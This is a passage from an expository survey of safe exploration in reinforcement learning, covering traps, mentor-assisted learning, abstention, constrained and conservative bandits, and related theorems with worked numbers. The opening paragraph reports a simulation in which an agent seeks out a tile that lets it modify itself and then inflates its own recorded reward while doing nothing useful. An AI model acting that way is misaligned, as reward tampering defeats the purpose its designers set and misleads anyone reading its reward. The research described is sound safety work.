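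The premise also fails if an agent can tamper with its own reward. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a simulation in which an agent searching for a source of reward came within six steps of a tile that let it modify itself. The agent went straight to the tile. From then on it did nothing useful to anyone else, but its recorded reward kept growing at the maximum rate.

The premise that any computable environment is possible is more open to dispute. The proof depends on a strange world in which the fourth press of a button brings Heaven, and an agent that could rule out such worlds wouldn't have to keep pressing. A commenter on LessWrong made this objection, pointing out that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that even under more realistic uncertainty, an agent must either give up some knowledge, and possibly some good policies, or risk destruction.

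The Heaven or Hell example supports Cohen's reply, because it needs only two possible worlds. Shortening the list of possible worlds helps the agent only if a single course of action is safe and rewarding in all the remaining ones.

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah argued that some exploration can be safe. Once an agent has a good model of its environment, it can try things with uncertain rewards if it is confident they will do no permanent harm. Shah gave the example of trying a new food, which may taste bad but almost certainly won't kill him. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that all exploration is dangerous, but the agent needs a basis for its confidence, and a diner is usually confident because other people have eaten the dish before. Shah also accepted that an agent that must never break a rule would need a mentor who already follows it.

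Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to childhood. Parents try to keep a child in surroundings where it can recover from almost any accident, so it might break an arm but not its neck, until it can judge for itself which unknown risks are too dangerous to take.

### One fixed policy or one for each lifetime

Even when an agent can safely gather evidence about a trap, it matters whether the agent knows how long it will run. Suppose the agent can make inspections before choosing in Heaven or Hell. Each inspection takes one step, earns nothing, and points to the right action with probability 0.6. The agent inspects until one action is ahead by k results, then takes that action.

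Each result in favour of an action multiplies the odds that it is the right one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the two worlds were equally likely at the start, a lead of k results gives odds of 1.5^k to 1. Reaching that lead takes about 5k inspections, because the right action's lead grows by an average of 0.2 per inspection. For a lead of 17, the agent needs about 85 inspections, and the odds are then about 985 to 1.

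The table compares an agent that always stops at a lead of 17 with one that chooses its lead based on the run's length.

| Length of the run | Expected regret with a lead of 17 | Lead chosen for this length | Expected regret with the chosen lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 86 | 17 | 86 |
| 1 million steps | 1,100 | 34 | 171 |
| 1 billion steps | 1.01 million | 51 | 256 |

With a fixed lead, the agent has a chance p of about 1 in 986 of ending up in Hell, and its regret eventually grows like pT. If the agent chooses a larger lead for a longer run, p falls roughly as 1/T and regret grows only logarithmically.

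No other fixed rule can avoid linear regret. Any evidence that leads the agent to take the first action could also turn up by bad luck in the world where that action leads to Hell. Any rule that ever acts therefore has some fixed chance of entering the trap in at least one of the two worlds. A rule that never acts also has linear regret, because the agent keeps inspecting when it could be in Heaven. By contrast, a bandit learner with the same doubts could go back and try the other option.

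Kosoy gets a sublinear bound despite traps by using a separate policy for each planning horizon. Her algorithm also needs an adviser that never enters a trap. The algorithm discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, at some risk of losing the true one. For a discount factor γ, the planning horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the threshold is proportional to 1/h^(1/4). Total regret is then at most of order h^(3/4), so the bound on average loss per step also falls as 1/h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that bound is 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.01 for 100 million.

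Agents with a small fixed risk of falling into a trap can have linear regret and still bring a large net benefit. With a lead of 17, about 99.9 percent of agents reach Heaven and gain 1 per step forever. If agents in Hell lose 9 per step, the expected total still grows by 0.99 per step. It would fall only if they lost more than about 985 per step.

An agent with no planned end can't match its caution to its lifetime. In an environment where new dangers keep appearing, it could plan for a thousand steps, then a million, then a billion, and accept a smaller risk at each stage. The sum of these risks would be finite, so the agent would have a positive chance of surviving forever. But greater caution later can't undo the risk it took in the first thousand steps.

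## Learning safely by asking for help

An agent that faces two unlabelled switches, one of which wrecks the machine, can only guess which is safe. If someone who knows the machine presses the safe switch while the agent watches, the agent learns which switch is dangerous without trying it. A *mentor* is an adviser who shows the agent what to do in its current situation.

An agent that asked at every step would be safe, but the mentor would be doing all the work. Researchers therefore set two aims:

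- The agent's reward should come close to the mentor's, so that its average regret per step, measured against the mentor, tends to zero.
- Requests for help should become rare, so that the share of steps with a request also tends to zero.

A program that orders stock, for example, would ask the warehouse manager about nearly every order at first and about hardly any later. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) pursued a similar goal for robots, which should call a person only when they need one, such as after pushing an object off the table. The person can then put the object back. It is harder to get an agent to ask for help before it makes a mistake that nobody can undo.

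### An adviser who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either choose an action itself or delegate the decision to an adviser. If it delegates, it sees what the adviser did and what happened next. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves.

The adviser can be mediocre, but it has to meet two conditions. It must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it must also take the best action with a probability above some fixed number ε.

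The algorithm combines posterior sampling, the method behind Thompson sampling, with a rule for when to delegate:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If every one of them gives the adviser some chance of taking this action in this state, the agent takes it.
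3. If any hypothesis on the list implies that the adviser would never take the action, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs and removes hypotheses that have become too improbable.

The check in step 2 works because the adviser never does anything fatal. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the adviser might take, so it can't lead into a trap.

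Each delegation also gives the agent evidence for choosing between conflicting hypotheses. Suppose there are two suppliers, and the agent wants to order from the first. Under one hypothesis, the first supplier is better and the adviser uses it for at least a tenth of orders. Under another, its goods would ruin the warehouse and the adviser never uses it. The agent delegates the order to the adviser. If the adviser orders from the first supplier, the second hypothesis is false. If the adviser avoids that supplier 44 times in a row, the odds shift towards the second hypothesis by a factor of at least 100.

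Because such disagreements get settled, delegations stay rare. Kosoy's bound on their number grows as h^(1/4), where h is the planning horizon in steps. Ignoring constants, the bound is 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 steps and 100 for 100 million steps.

However, the bound on the average loss per step contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound is uninformative unless the horizon exceeds about 10^12 steps. The analysis also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm's settings to the horizon.

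### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues dropped the restriction to finite lists. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment possible. It also has beliefs about the mentor's policy and updates them only when the mentor acts. When it isn't deferring to the mentor, it follows the plan with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs, and it never explores by itself.

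Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. For every possible length of mentor control, it calculates the *expected information gain*, which is how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor takes over for that long. The probability of deferring rises in proportion to this gain, up to a limit for each length. In a simple bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, the expected gain from trying an option again after n trials falls roughly as 1/n.

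Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of deferring tends to zero. If it kept returning to some fixed level above zero, the mentor would take over infinitely often, and Mentee would gain at least a fixed amount of information each time, on average. The total gain would then be infinite, which is impossible because Mentee starts with only finitely many bits of uncertainty.

They also proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. If its own plan would earn less, it would change the plan.

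Mentee was tested on the 100-cell grid where the agents that explored for themselves fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three other agents. The mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a source of reward, and Mentee was slow to return.

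The test was favourable to Mentee. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chooses at random from some non-empty set of the four directions. There are 15 such sets, so its uncertainty about the mentor was about 391 bits for the whole grid. The mentor's real policy was also among the possibilities it considered. A human mentor would be much harder to model.

Mentee's guarantee also has a gap because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, only its exploration is safe. When Mentee follows its own plan, it may generalise badly and destroy itself. The theorem about reward doesn't rule this out because, like asymptotic optimality, it concerns only Mentee's performance from its present situation onwards, even if Mentee is already in a trap.

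### When asking is not enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues studied when an agent with a mentor can be sure of surviving. They first proved that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps T, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof uses an environment divided into sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, for an average of 1 in 40,000.

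An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. If half of its guesses are wrong, it takes about 450,000 risky steps, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one, and with a million, wrong guesses would do so little harm that it would survive almost 90 percent of the time. But Plaut and colleagues show that as T grows, there is always some number of sections in between for which an agent fails if its requests become rare.

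For the agent to succeed, the mentor's choices must follow a pattern that the agent can learn from a limited number of answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force the agent to make. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out, so that no small set of them is too likely. Both dimension conditions are standard for learning when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues also assume that similar situations call for similar actions. They conclude that whatever an agent can learn without catastrophic risk, it can also learn with such a risk if it can ask for help.

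### Why the total risk has to vanish

Ordinary regret theorems require the average loss per step to tend to zero. This requirement is far too weak when a mistake can end everything. Suppose an agent has to last a million steps, and its mentor is perfectly safe. The table shows three levels of risk per step, all of which tend to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

| Risk per step | Risk for T = 1 million | Sum over all steps | Chance of survival |
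|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 1/T | 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 1/T^(5/4) | 1 in 32 million | 0.03 | 97% |

The last row is the only one where the sum shrinks as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to tend to zero as T grows.

The requirement compares agents built for different lifetimes. It doesn't ask for a single agent's summed risk to fall as it takes more steps, which would be impossible. As with the inspections in Heaven or Hell, an agent planned for a longer run must be more cautious from the start.

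Plaut and colleagues note that an agent does not need to know T if it uses a standard "doubling" method, which plans for one stage at a time and makes each stage twice as long as the one before. The risk from the first stage remains, but in the one-dimensional case below, the bounds for all the stages add up to only about six times the bound for the first. An agent with no planned end can therefore keep its total risk small by treating its first stage as very long.

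### From rare answers to high reward

*Avoiding Catastrophe* dealt only with survival and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward with few requests for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They compared the agent with a separate run of the mentor from the same starting state, so falling into a trap counts against the agent.

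The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns one problem into a simpler one. An example with a million steps shows what each reduction contributes. It assumes a Littlestone dimension of 1 and ignores other constants.

The agent uses a standard learning algorithm designed to receive the right answer after every step. It asks the mentor on about 32,000 of the million steps, chosen at random, and trains the algorithm only on those. The Littlestone dimension is 1, so the algorithm makes at most one mistake on the steps where the agent asks. These steps are a random sample of about one in 32, so the algorithm makes at most about 32 mistakes on average over the full run. In general, if the algorithm makes at most R mistakes on k sampled steps, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is at most R × T/k.

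Even one of those 32 mistakes could be fatal, so the agent also asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. When the algorithm proposes an action, the agent looks for the nearest earlier situation where it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is within a small distance of the current one, here 0.001, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

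Suppose a program that reads X-rays is deciding whether to ignore a 3.1 mm spot. If a doctor has told it to ignore a 3 mm spot that otherwise looks the same, ignoring this one is probably safe too. If the closest match is a 1 mm spot, the program should ask the doctor. Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing an answer from a situation at distance x adds at most L × x to the risk, where L is a constant. If L = 1 and the program only reuses answers from within a distance of 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, and 32 mistakes add at most 0.032.

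**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** Avoiding catastrophe doesn't by itself guarantee a high reward, because an agent that never moves may avoid every crash and still earn nothing. To link the two, the proof uses the fact that the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes its risk. The agent therefore behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee covers every definition that satisfies the assumptions, including one that counts leaving the path the mentor would have taken as a catastrophe.

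Plaut and colleagues divide the agent's regret in two. One part comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own situations, and it is at most the total extra risk R. The other part comes from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. At any step, the chance that a mistake has moved the agent off the mentor's path is at most R. Being off the path loses at most 1 per step, so this part is at most T × R. The total is

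regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

With R = 0.032, the agent's regret over a million steps is at most about 32,000. If R stayed constant as T grew, the bound on regret would grow in proportion to T, which is a second reason why the total risk has to vanish.

With a Littlestone dimension of 20, all these bounds would be 20 times as large. The bound on the extra risk would be 64 percent, which is of little use, so the agent would need a longer run or more requests.

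### The cost of many dimensions

In the example, a single number describes each situation. If it takes n numbers, the bounds on both regret and requests are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to constants and, for regret in some cases, a logarithm of T. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so both grow more slowly than T. The table gives the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

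| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of steps with a request, 1 million steps | Share, 1 trillion steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1% | 10^12 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 18% | 3.2% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 28% | 10^44 |

A million steps therefore involve about 32,000 requests for help in one dimension and more than 530,000 in ten. The number grows with dimension because the agent needs a familiar case near every situation it may meet. Spacing these cases 0.1 apart along every dimension takes 10 of them in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten.

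The traps don't seem to be the reason the regret bound is so high. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012, for environments with infinitely many states in which the agent can recover from every mistake.

Plaut and colleagues admit that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking for help. A better description of the situations could also help, since a program may need only a few of the thousands of numbers in a photograph to decide what to do.

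The regret bound doesn't include a penalty for requests. Plaut and colleagues keep regret and requests separate because it isn't clear how to weigh one against the other, but a calculation of net benefit has to combine them. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.5 per step and each request carries a penalty of 5. In one dimension, the agent's guaranteed total after a million steps is about 500,000 − 32,000 (regret) − 160,000 (requests) = 308,000. In ten dimensions, the penalties for requests alone come to about 2.7 million, and the guaranteed total doesn't become positive until about step 10^24. It eventually grows without limit, because any fixed penalty per request matters less as requests become rarer.

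### What the guarantee assumes

The assumption that similar situations call for similar actions seems to fail at sharp thresholds. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot could be fatally wrong for one of 3.1 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that these two spots would then not be similar, and that a good description of the situation would place them far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to know this description or the constant L, as long as it can tell how far a new situation is from the old ones.

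This reply saves the assumption by requiring the measure of distance to reflect every difference that affects safety, including differences nobody has thought of. Some such assumption is necessary, though. If any departure from the mentor's action could be immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible in general if requests for help are to become rare.

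The algorithm also needs to measure these distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. Even if a detector misses only one unfamiliar situation in a thousand, an agent that meets a thousand of them has a 63 percent chance of acting without help at least once.

The mentor must also be available at every step and answer before the agent acts. A doctor supervising a surgical robot may manage this, but a driver who has half a second to take over may not. Plaut and colleagues accept that a mentor may not always be available, and *Learning When Not to Learn* starts from the same point and studies agents that have no mentor.

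Even when a mentor is available, the mentor may make fatal mistakes. If the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making one on each step, the mentor's chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that does almost as well is no safer. Plaut and colleagues reply that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should employ a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest that perhaps people should avoid the application.

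Kosoy's condition on the adviser can also be more demanding than it sounds. If a gas leak is already threatening the warehouse, every wasted step lowers the long-run reward anyone can expect. To avoid ever lowering it, the adviser would have to handle the leak optimally.

These methods require less of a mentor than supervision does in one respect, because a supervisor has to recognise dangerous actions to block them. Cohen and colleagues prefer supervision where it works, because it interferes less with the agent. But they argue that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise them as dangerous if an agent proposed them. An agent that leaves its exploration to the mentor benefits from such habits without anyone having to explain them.

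An agent might also learn to correct a mentor's errors. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies an agent that buys answers from experts while it is still learning how to adjust them. Its regret bound includes both poor buying decisions and the errors the agent makes before it has learned the right adjustments. Such errors are acceptable in forecasting, but a single one could be fatal near a trap.

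The last premise is that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. If the mentor is an experienced surgeon, nobody can write down such a class with any confidence. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption standard but limiting, and say the same of the assumption that the agent can observe its situation completely. They suggest that future work could relax both.

The proof also requires one policy in the class to match the mentor exactly. A mentor who answers the same question differently on different days would break this condition. General learning algorithms tolerate such a mentor, but their regret grows roughly as √T, which Plaut and colleagues note is too fast for the final step of the proof.

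Even a suitable policy class may be too large to use. In one version of the algorithm, the agent keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation to the class. For a million steps and a VC dimension of 10, the standard bound on the size of that approximation is about 10^76 policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Doing better than the mentor

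Whether an agent can outperform its mentor depends on what it learns from. Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to be able to do so. In an ordinary bandit no action is dangerous, so even an adviser who chooses at random meets her conditions. Suppose one of ten suppliers always delivers on time, the others never do, and each timely delivery earns 1. The random adviser averages 0.1 per order, while the agent's average approaches 1 as its planning horizon grows. The adviser must sometimes take the best action, and the bounds weaken if it does so less often.

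Mentee has no such guarantee, but it can outdo its mentor because it learns from rewards and makes its own plans. In the grid, it returned to sources of reward that its mentor found only by chance. However, making its own plans can also lead it into a trap if a plan is based on a false belief.

Plaut and colleagues' agent never uses its rewards. It learns only to do what the mentor would do, so it cannot discover that another action would earn more. The theorem holds even if the mentor is far from optimal, but it guarantees only a reward close to the mentor's. By the accounting identity, that guarantees an unbounded total only if the mentor gains on average.

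## Learning safely by holding back

Many agents have to act without a mentor. They can still learn safely if they have something to fall back on, such as an action they know to be harmless, a cautious policy that already works, or a known limit on the damage they may do. How much benefit they lose by holding back depends partly on whether they learn anything in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists worked out the easiest case, in which agents receive information without having to act for it.

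### The value of keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest for farming. They show that keeping the forest is worth more if the owner expects to learn about its value, because the owner can still clear it later.

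Suppose farmland earns 60 in each of two periods. The forest earns 40 in the first period. In the second, it earns 110 if it contains a valuable plant and nothing if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely.

- **Clear now.** The owner earns 60 + 60 = 120.
- **Keep the forest, but learn nothing.** The forest's expected earnings in the second period are 55, so the owner clears it then and earns 40 + 60 = 100.
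- **Keep the forest and learn whether the plant is there.** The owner then earns 110 from the forest or 60 from clearing it, which averages 85. With the first 40, that makes 125.

Without learning, clearing now is better by 20. With learning, waiting is better by 5. The 25 that learning adds to the value of waiting is the *option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives it as

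option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

where E stands for the expected value, and "keep" and "clear" are the second-period earnings from each choice. It is never negative, because an owner who receives information can always ignore it. The argument doesn't assume any dislike of risk.

Option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the forest earned only 30 in the first period, waiting would be worth 115, and the owner should clear it at once. The 1974 results also cover only all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. For other choices, such as how much of a forest to clear, later economists found cases where the prospect of learning makes people less cautious. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that these exceptions are unusual.

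Unlike the forest's owner, a learning agent often doesn't learn just by waiting. A program that never starts an unfamiliar machine won't find out whether the machine is dangerous. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay has no benefit if it brings no information.

### Commit or abstain

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), Liaw and Plaut study an agent that learns nothing when it holds back. At each step it sees a situation and either *commits* by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. For example, a program trained to operate a forklift with loads of one weight might encounter a much heavier load. It can commit by lifting as usual or abstain by leaving the load where it is.

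The model has one fully familiar situation, in which committing earns a positive reward. The agent knows how far every other situation is from this one. The reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so committing in a moderately unfamiliar situation can do only moderate harm.

Liaw and Plaut first proved that one careless try can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose the distance from the familiar situation is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on, and committing at distance x earns 1 − x. Each possible distance adds 1/2 to the average distance (1 × 1/2, 2 × 1/4, 4 × 1/8, …), so the average is infinite. An agent that always commits on its first step therefore has an infinite expected loss. Later good choices can't offset this loss, because the agent is compared at every step with the better of its two actions, which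 it can never beat.

UCB1 begins by trying every option once, so it is careless in this sense. But three quarters of first tries lose at most 1, and the expected loss is infinite only because of extremely rare and large losses. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from one try is finite too, though it may be more than the agent can recover.

Caution doesn't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose an agent runs for T steps and every situation lies at distance T. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − T in a bad world, and the two worlds are equally likely.

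1. Until the agent commits, it sees nothing that distinguishes the two worlds.
2. If it never commits, it misses T in the good world and nothing in the bad one, so its average regret is T/2.
3. If it commits even once, it loses at least T − 1 in the bad world, so its average regret is at least (T − 1)/2.
4. In at least one of the worlds, its expected regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500,000 for a million steps.

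This is the Heaven or Hell problem with one enormous loss instead of a trap. The proof works only if situations become more unfamiliar as the planned run gets longer. If their distance from familiar situations stayed fixed, the agent could make up for one bad try over a long enough run.

### The trusted region

Between these two extremes, an agent can learn without help. Liaw and Plaut propose this algorithm for a run of T steps, where n numbers describe each situation:

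1. Abstain in every situation further than about ln T from the familiar one. The rest is the trusted region.
2. Divide the trusted region into small cells with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. For each cell, record the average reward from committing there. Add a margin for chance and for differences within the cell.
4. If the result is below zero, abstain in that cell from then on. Otherwise, commit and update the average.

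For a million steps and n = 1, the trusted region extends to a distance of 13.8 and the cells are 0.01 wide. If L = 1, one mistake inside the region loses at most about 14, which is tolerable over a million steps. Within the region, the agent is as optimistic as UCB1.

The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first term comes from experiments inside the trusted region. The second comes from abstaining outside it, where committing might have earned up to 1 per step. If the situations come from one fixed source, both terms grow more slowly than T.

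How much more slowly depends on how often unfamiliar situations occur. If the share of situations beyond distance r falls as e^(−r), the second term is about 1 for the whole run. If the share falls only as 1/r, the agent abstains outside the region on 7 percent of steps in a run of a million steps, and on 3.6 percent in a run of a trillion. The first term is also large and, even with n = 1 and constants ignored, exceeds T until about step 25 million.

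If nearly familiar situations come up regularly, the best policy's average reward is positive, so the agent's expected total grows without limit.

The agent must know L and the noise level in advance, and situations must be independent of one another. The model also contains no traps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in the model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, which isn't true of an accident that destroys the agent.

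### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) deal with traps directly. They observe that a novice flying a model helicopter stays low enough to land safely by switching the engine off, and that skiers avoid valleys with no lift out. Their agent explores only in ways that ensure that, if an operator recalls it at a random moment, it has a policy for returning home that succeeds with at least a chosen probability, such as 99 percent.

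Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Knowing that some way back exists isn't enough, because the agent may not know which way it is. For example, a skier may know that one of two unmarked trails leads to the lift and the other over a cliff, but not which is which. The skier has no safe plan even though one of the trails is safe.

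Checking this requirement exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. The algorithm instead uses a stricter requirement that a computer can check quickly. It plans with an average of the possible environments and subtracts a penalty wherever they differ. The agent stays safe at the chosen level but may reject some safe routes.

The agent needs prior beliefs, such as that steep ground usually continues, to judge places before it visits them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested this with a simulated rover on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover predicted the slope of nearby ground from what it had measured, and it entered a place only if the place was safe and it could get back. It explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. A rover that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck,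 and one that moved at random eventually attempted an unsafe action.

An agent with no planned end needs more than a fixed safety level. It must raise the level fast enough to keep the sum of the risks finite.

### Limits on cost

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP that records costs separately from rewards. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit, so a high reward can't make up for excessive damage.

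The agent can explore more when the cost of its safe option is further below the limit. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), the limit applies in each round to the expected cost of the agent's policy, which may choose among options at random. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe option costs 8, and an untested option costs at most 100. If the agent picks the untested option with probability p, its expected cost is at most 8 + 92p, so p can be as high as about 2.2 percent. If the safe option cost 9.8, p could be only about 0.2 percent. If the untested option's cost had no upper bound, the agent could never try it.

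Liaw and Plaut note that methods that learn without breaking such a limit generally rely on knowing the maximum cost of a single step and the gap between the safe option's cost and the limit. A smaller gap means slower learning and more regret. The limit applies to the expected cost, so it permits an occasional cost of 100. That may be acceptable if the cost is a fine or wear on a machine, but not if it means the machine is destroyed.

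### Never far below a baseline

A company may want to experiment without ever falling far behind what it earns now. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a website that can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any time. They require the learner's total revenue at every step to stay above 90 percent of what the existing design would have earned by then.

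Suppose the existing design earns 0.5 per visitor, so the requirement is 0.45 per visitor. Each visitor who sees the existing design adds 0.05 to a budget for experiments. A new design might earn nothing, so showing it to one visitor can use up 0.45 of the budget. The learner can therefore run one such test after every nine visitors who see the existing design. Once there is enough evidence that a new design earns more than 0.45 per visitor, showing it no longer draws on the budget.

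The simplest approach is to save up the whole budget first. If the learner might lose 1,000 while it experiments, it has to show the existing design to 20,000 visitors before it starts. If the best design earns 0.1 more per visitor, the delay alone loses another 2,000. Wu and colleagues' algorithm instead experiments while it builds up the budget. It picks the design with the highest upper confidence bound, but shows it only if a cautious estimate of the total would still meet the requirement. Saving up first multiplies the bound on regret, by a factor of about 20 in this example, whereas their method only adds a term to it. They proved that no algorithm can avoid an added term of this kind in the worst case.

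This is an unusually strong guarantee of net benefit. If the learner's confidence intervals hold, its cumulative expected reward is at least 0.45 per visitor from the start, so it avoids the early deficit that ordinary learners build up. The guarantee assumes that no design can earn less than zero, so it would not cover a test that could bankrupt the company.

Wu and colleagues first assume that the learner knows what the existing design earns, then show that having to learn this adds little difficulty. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also drops the assumption, in a more general setting, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to MDPs. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the requirement to each round separately, so the learner can't use earlier gains to offset possible losses from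 a risky test, and has to infer what an untried action would earn from its results with similar actions.

### A cautious policy that takes over

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a complete cautious policy to fall back on, which designers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the environment with several neural networks, and treats the model as uncertain wherever the networks disagree. The designer limits the expected cost of each episode, for example for hitting obstacles. Before each action, the agent does the following:

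1. It adds up the costs so far in this episode.
2. It estimates the further cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.
3. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, it lets the cautious policy choose.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the costs so far are 4. If the agent estimates further costs of 5, the total is 9 and it goes ahead. In an unfamiliar situation, the penalty might raise the estimate to 7, which brings the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

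The agent plans inside its learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. This teaches it to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. The resulting data make the model more certain, so takeovers become rarer.

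Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Over N episodes, the regret is at most of order √N × Γ^(7/2), where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment from its data. This bound is sublinear in N if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

The cautious policy must be safe in every environment the agent considers possible, and the model's error margins must be correct. The agent also starts afresh after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open the case of a single run without resets, which matters most when damage is permanent.

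The first tests of SOOPER used five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with different physics. SOOPER met the safety constraint on all five throughout training, and performed about as well as or better than every competing method that also met it. It also improved on a cautious policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. Finally, SOOPER had to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, steering 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, it ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and met the constraint throughout training.

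The reported costs are averages, usually over 128 runs in simulation and over five repetitions with the car. They are consistent with the guarantee, which is also about expected cost, but they couldn't reveal an accident that happens once in 10,000 runs.

### Low regret and an unlimited worst moment

Regret adds up shortfalls over a whole run, so a low total can hide one terrible moment. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, shows how completely the two can diverge. Ho studies a system with a single number x, such as a machine's deviation from its target position. At each step,

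next x = a × x + u + w

where u is the controller's correction and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The factor a is constant but unknown. Suppose it lies between −5 and 5, and x starts at 0.

No controller can guarantee that the deviation stays below 6. A disturbance can first push x from 0 to 1, and the controller learns nothing about a from this, because a × 0 is 0 for every a. If the controller then does nothing, a could be 5 and another disturbance could bring x to 6. If it corrects, a could have the sign that makes the correction harmful, and the deviation would be larger than 6.

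Ho found a controller that never lets the deviation exceed 6. It tracks the range of values of a that fit its observations and acts as if a were the midpoint of that range. It never experiments. A test input of size 1 at the start would raise the largest possible deviation from 6 to 11.

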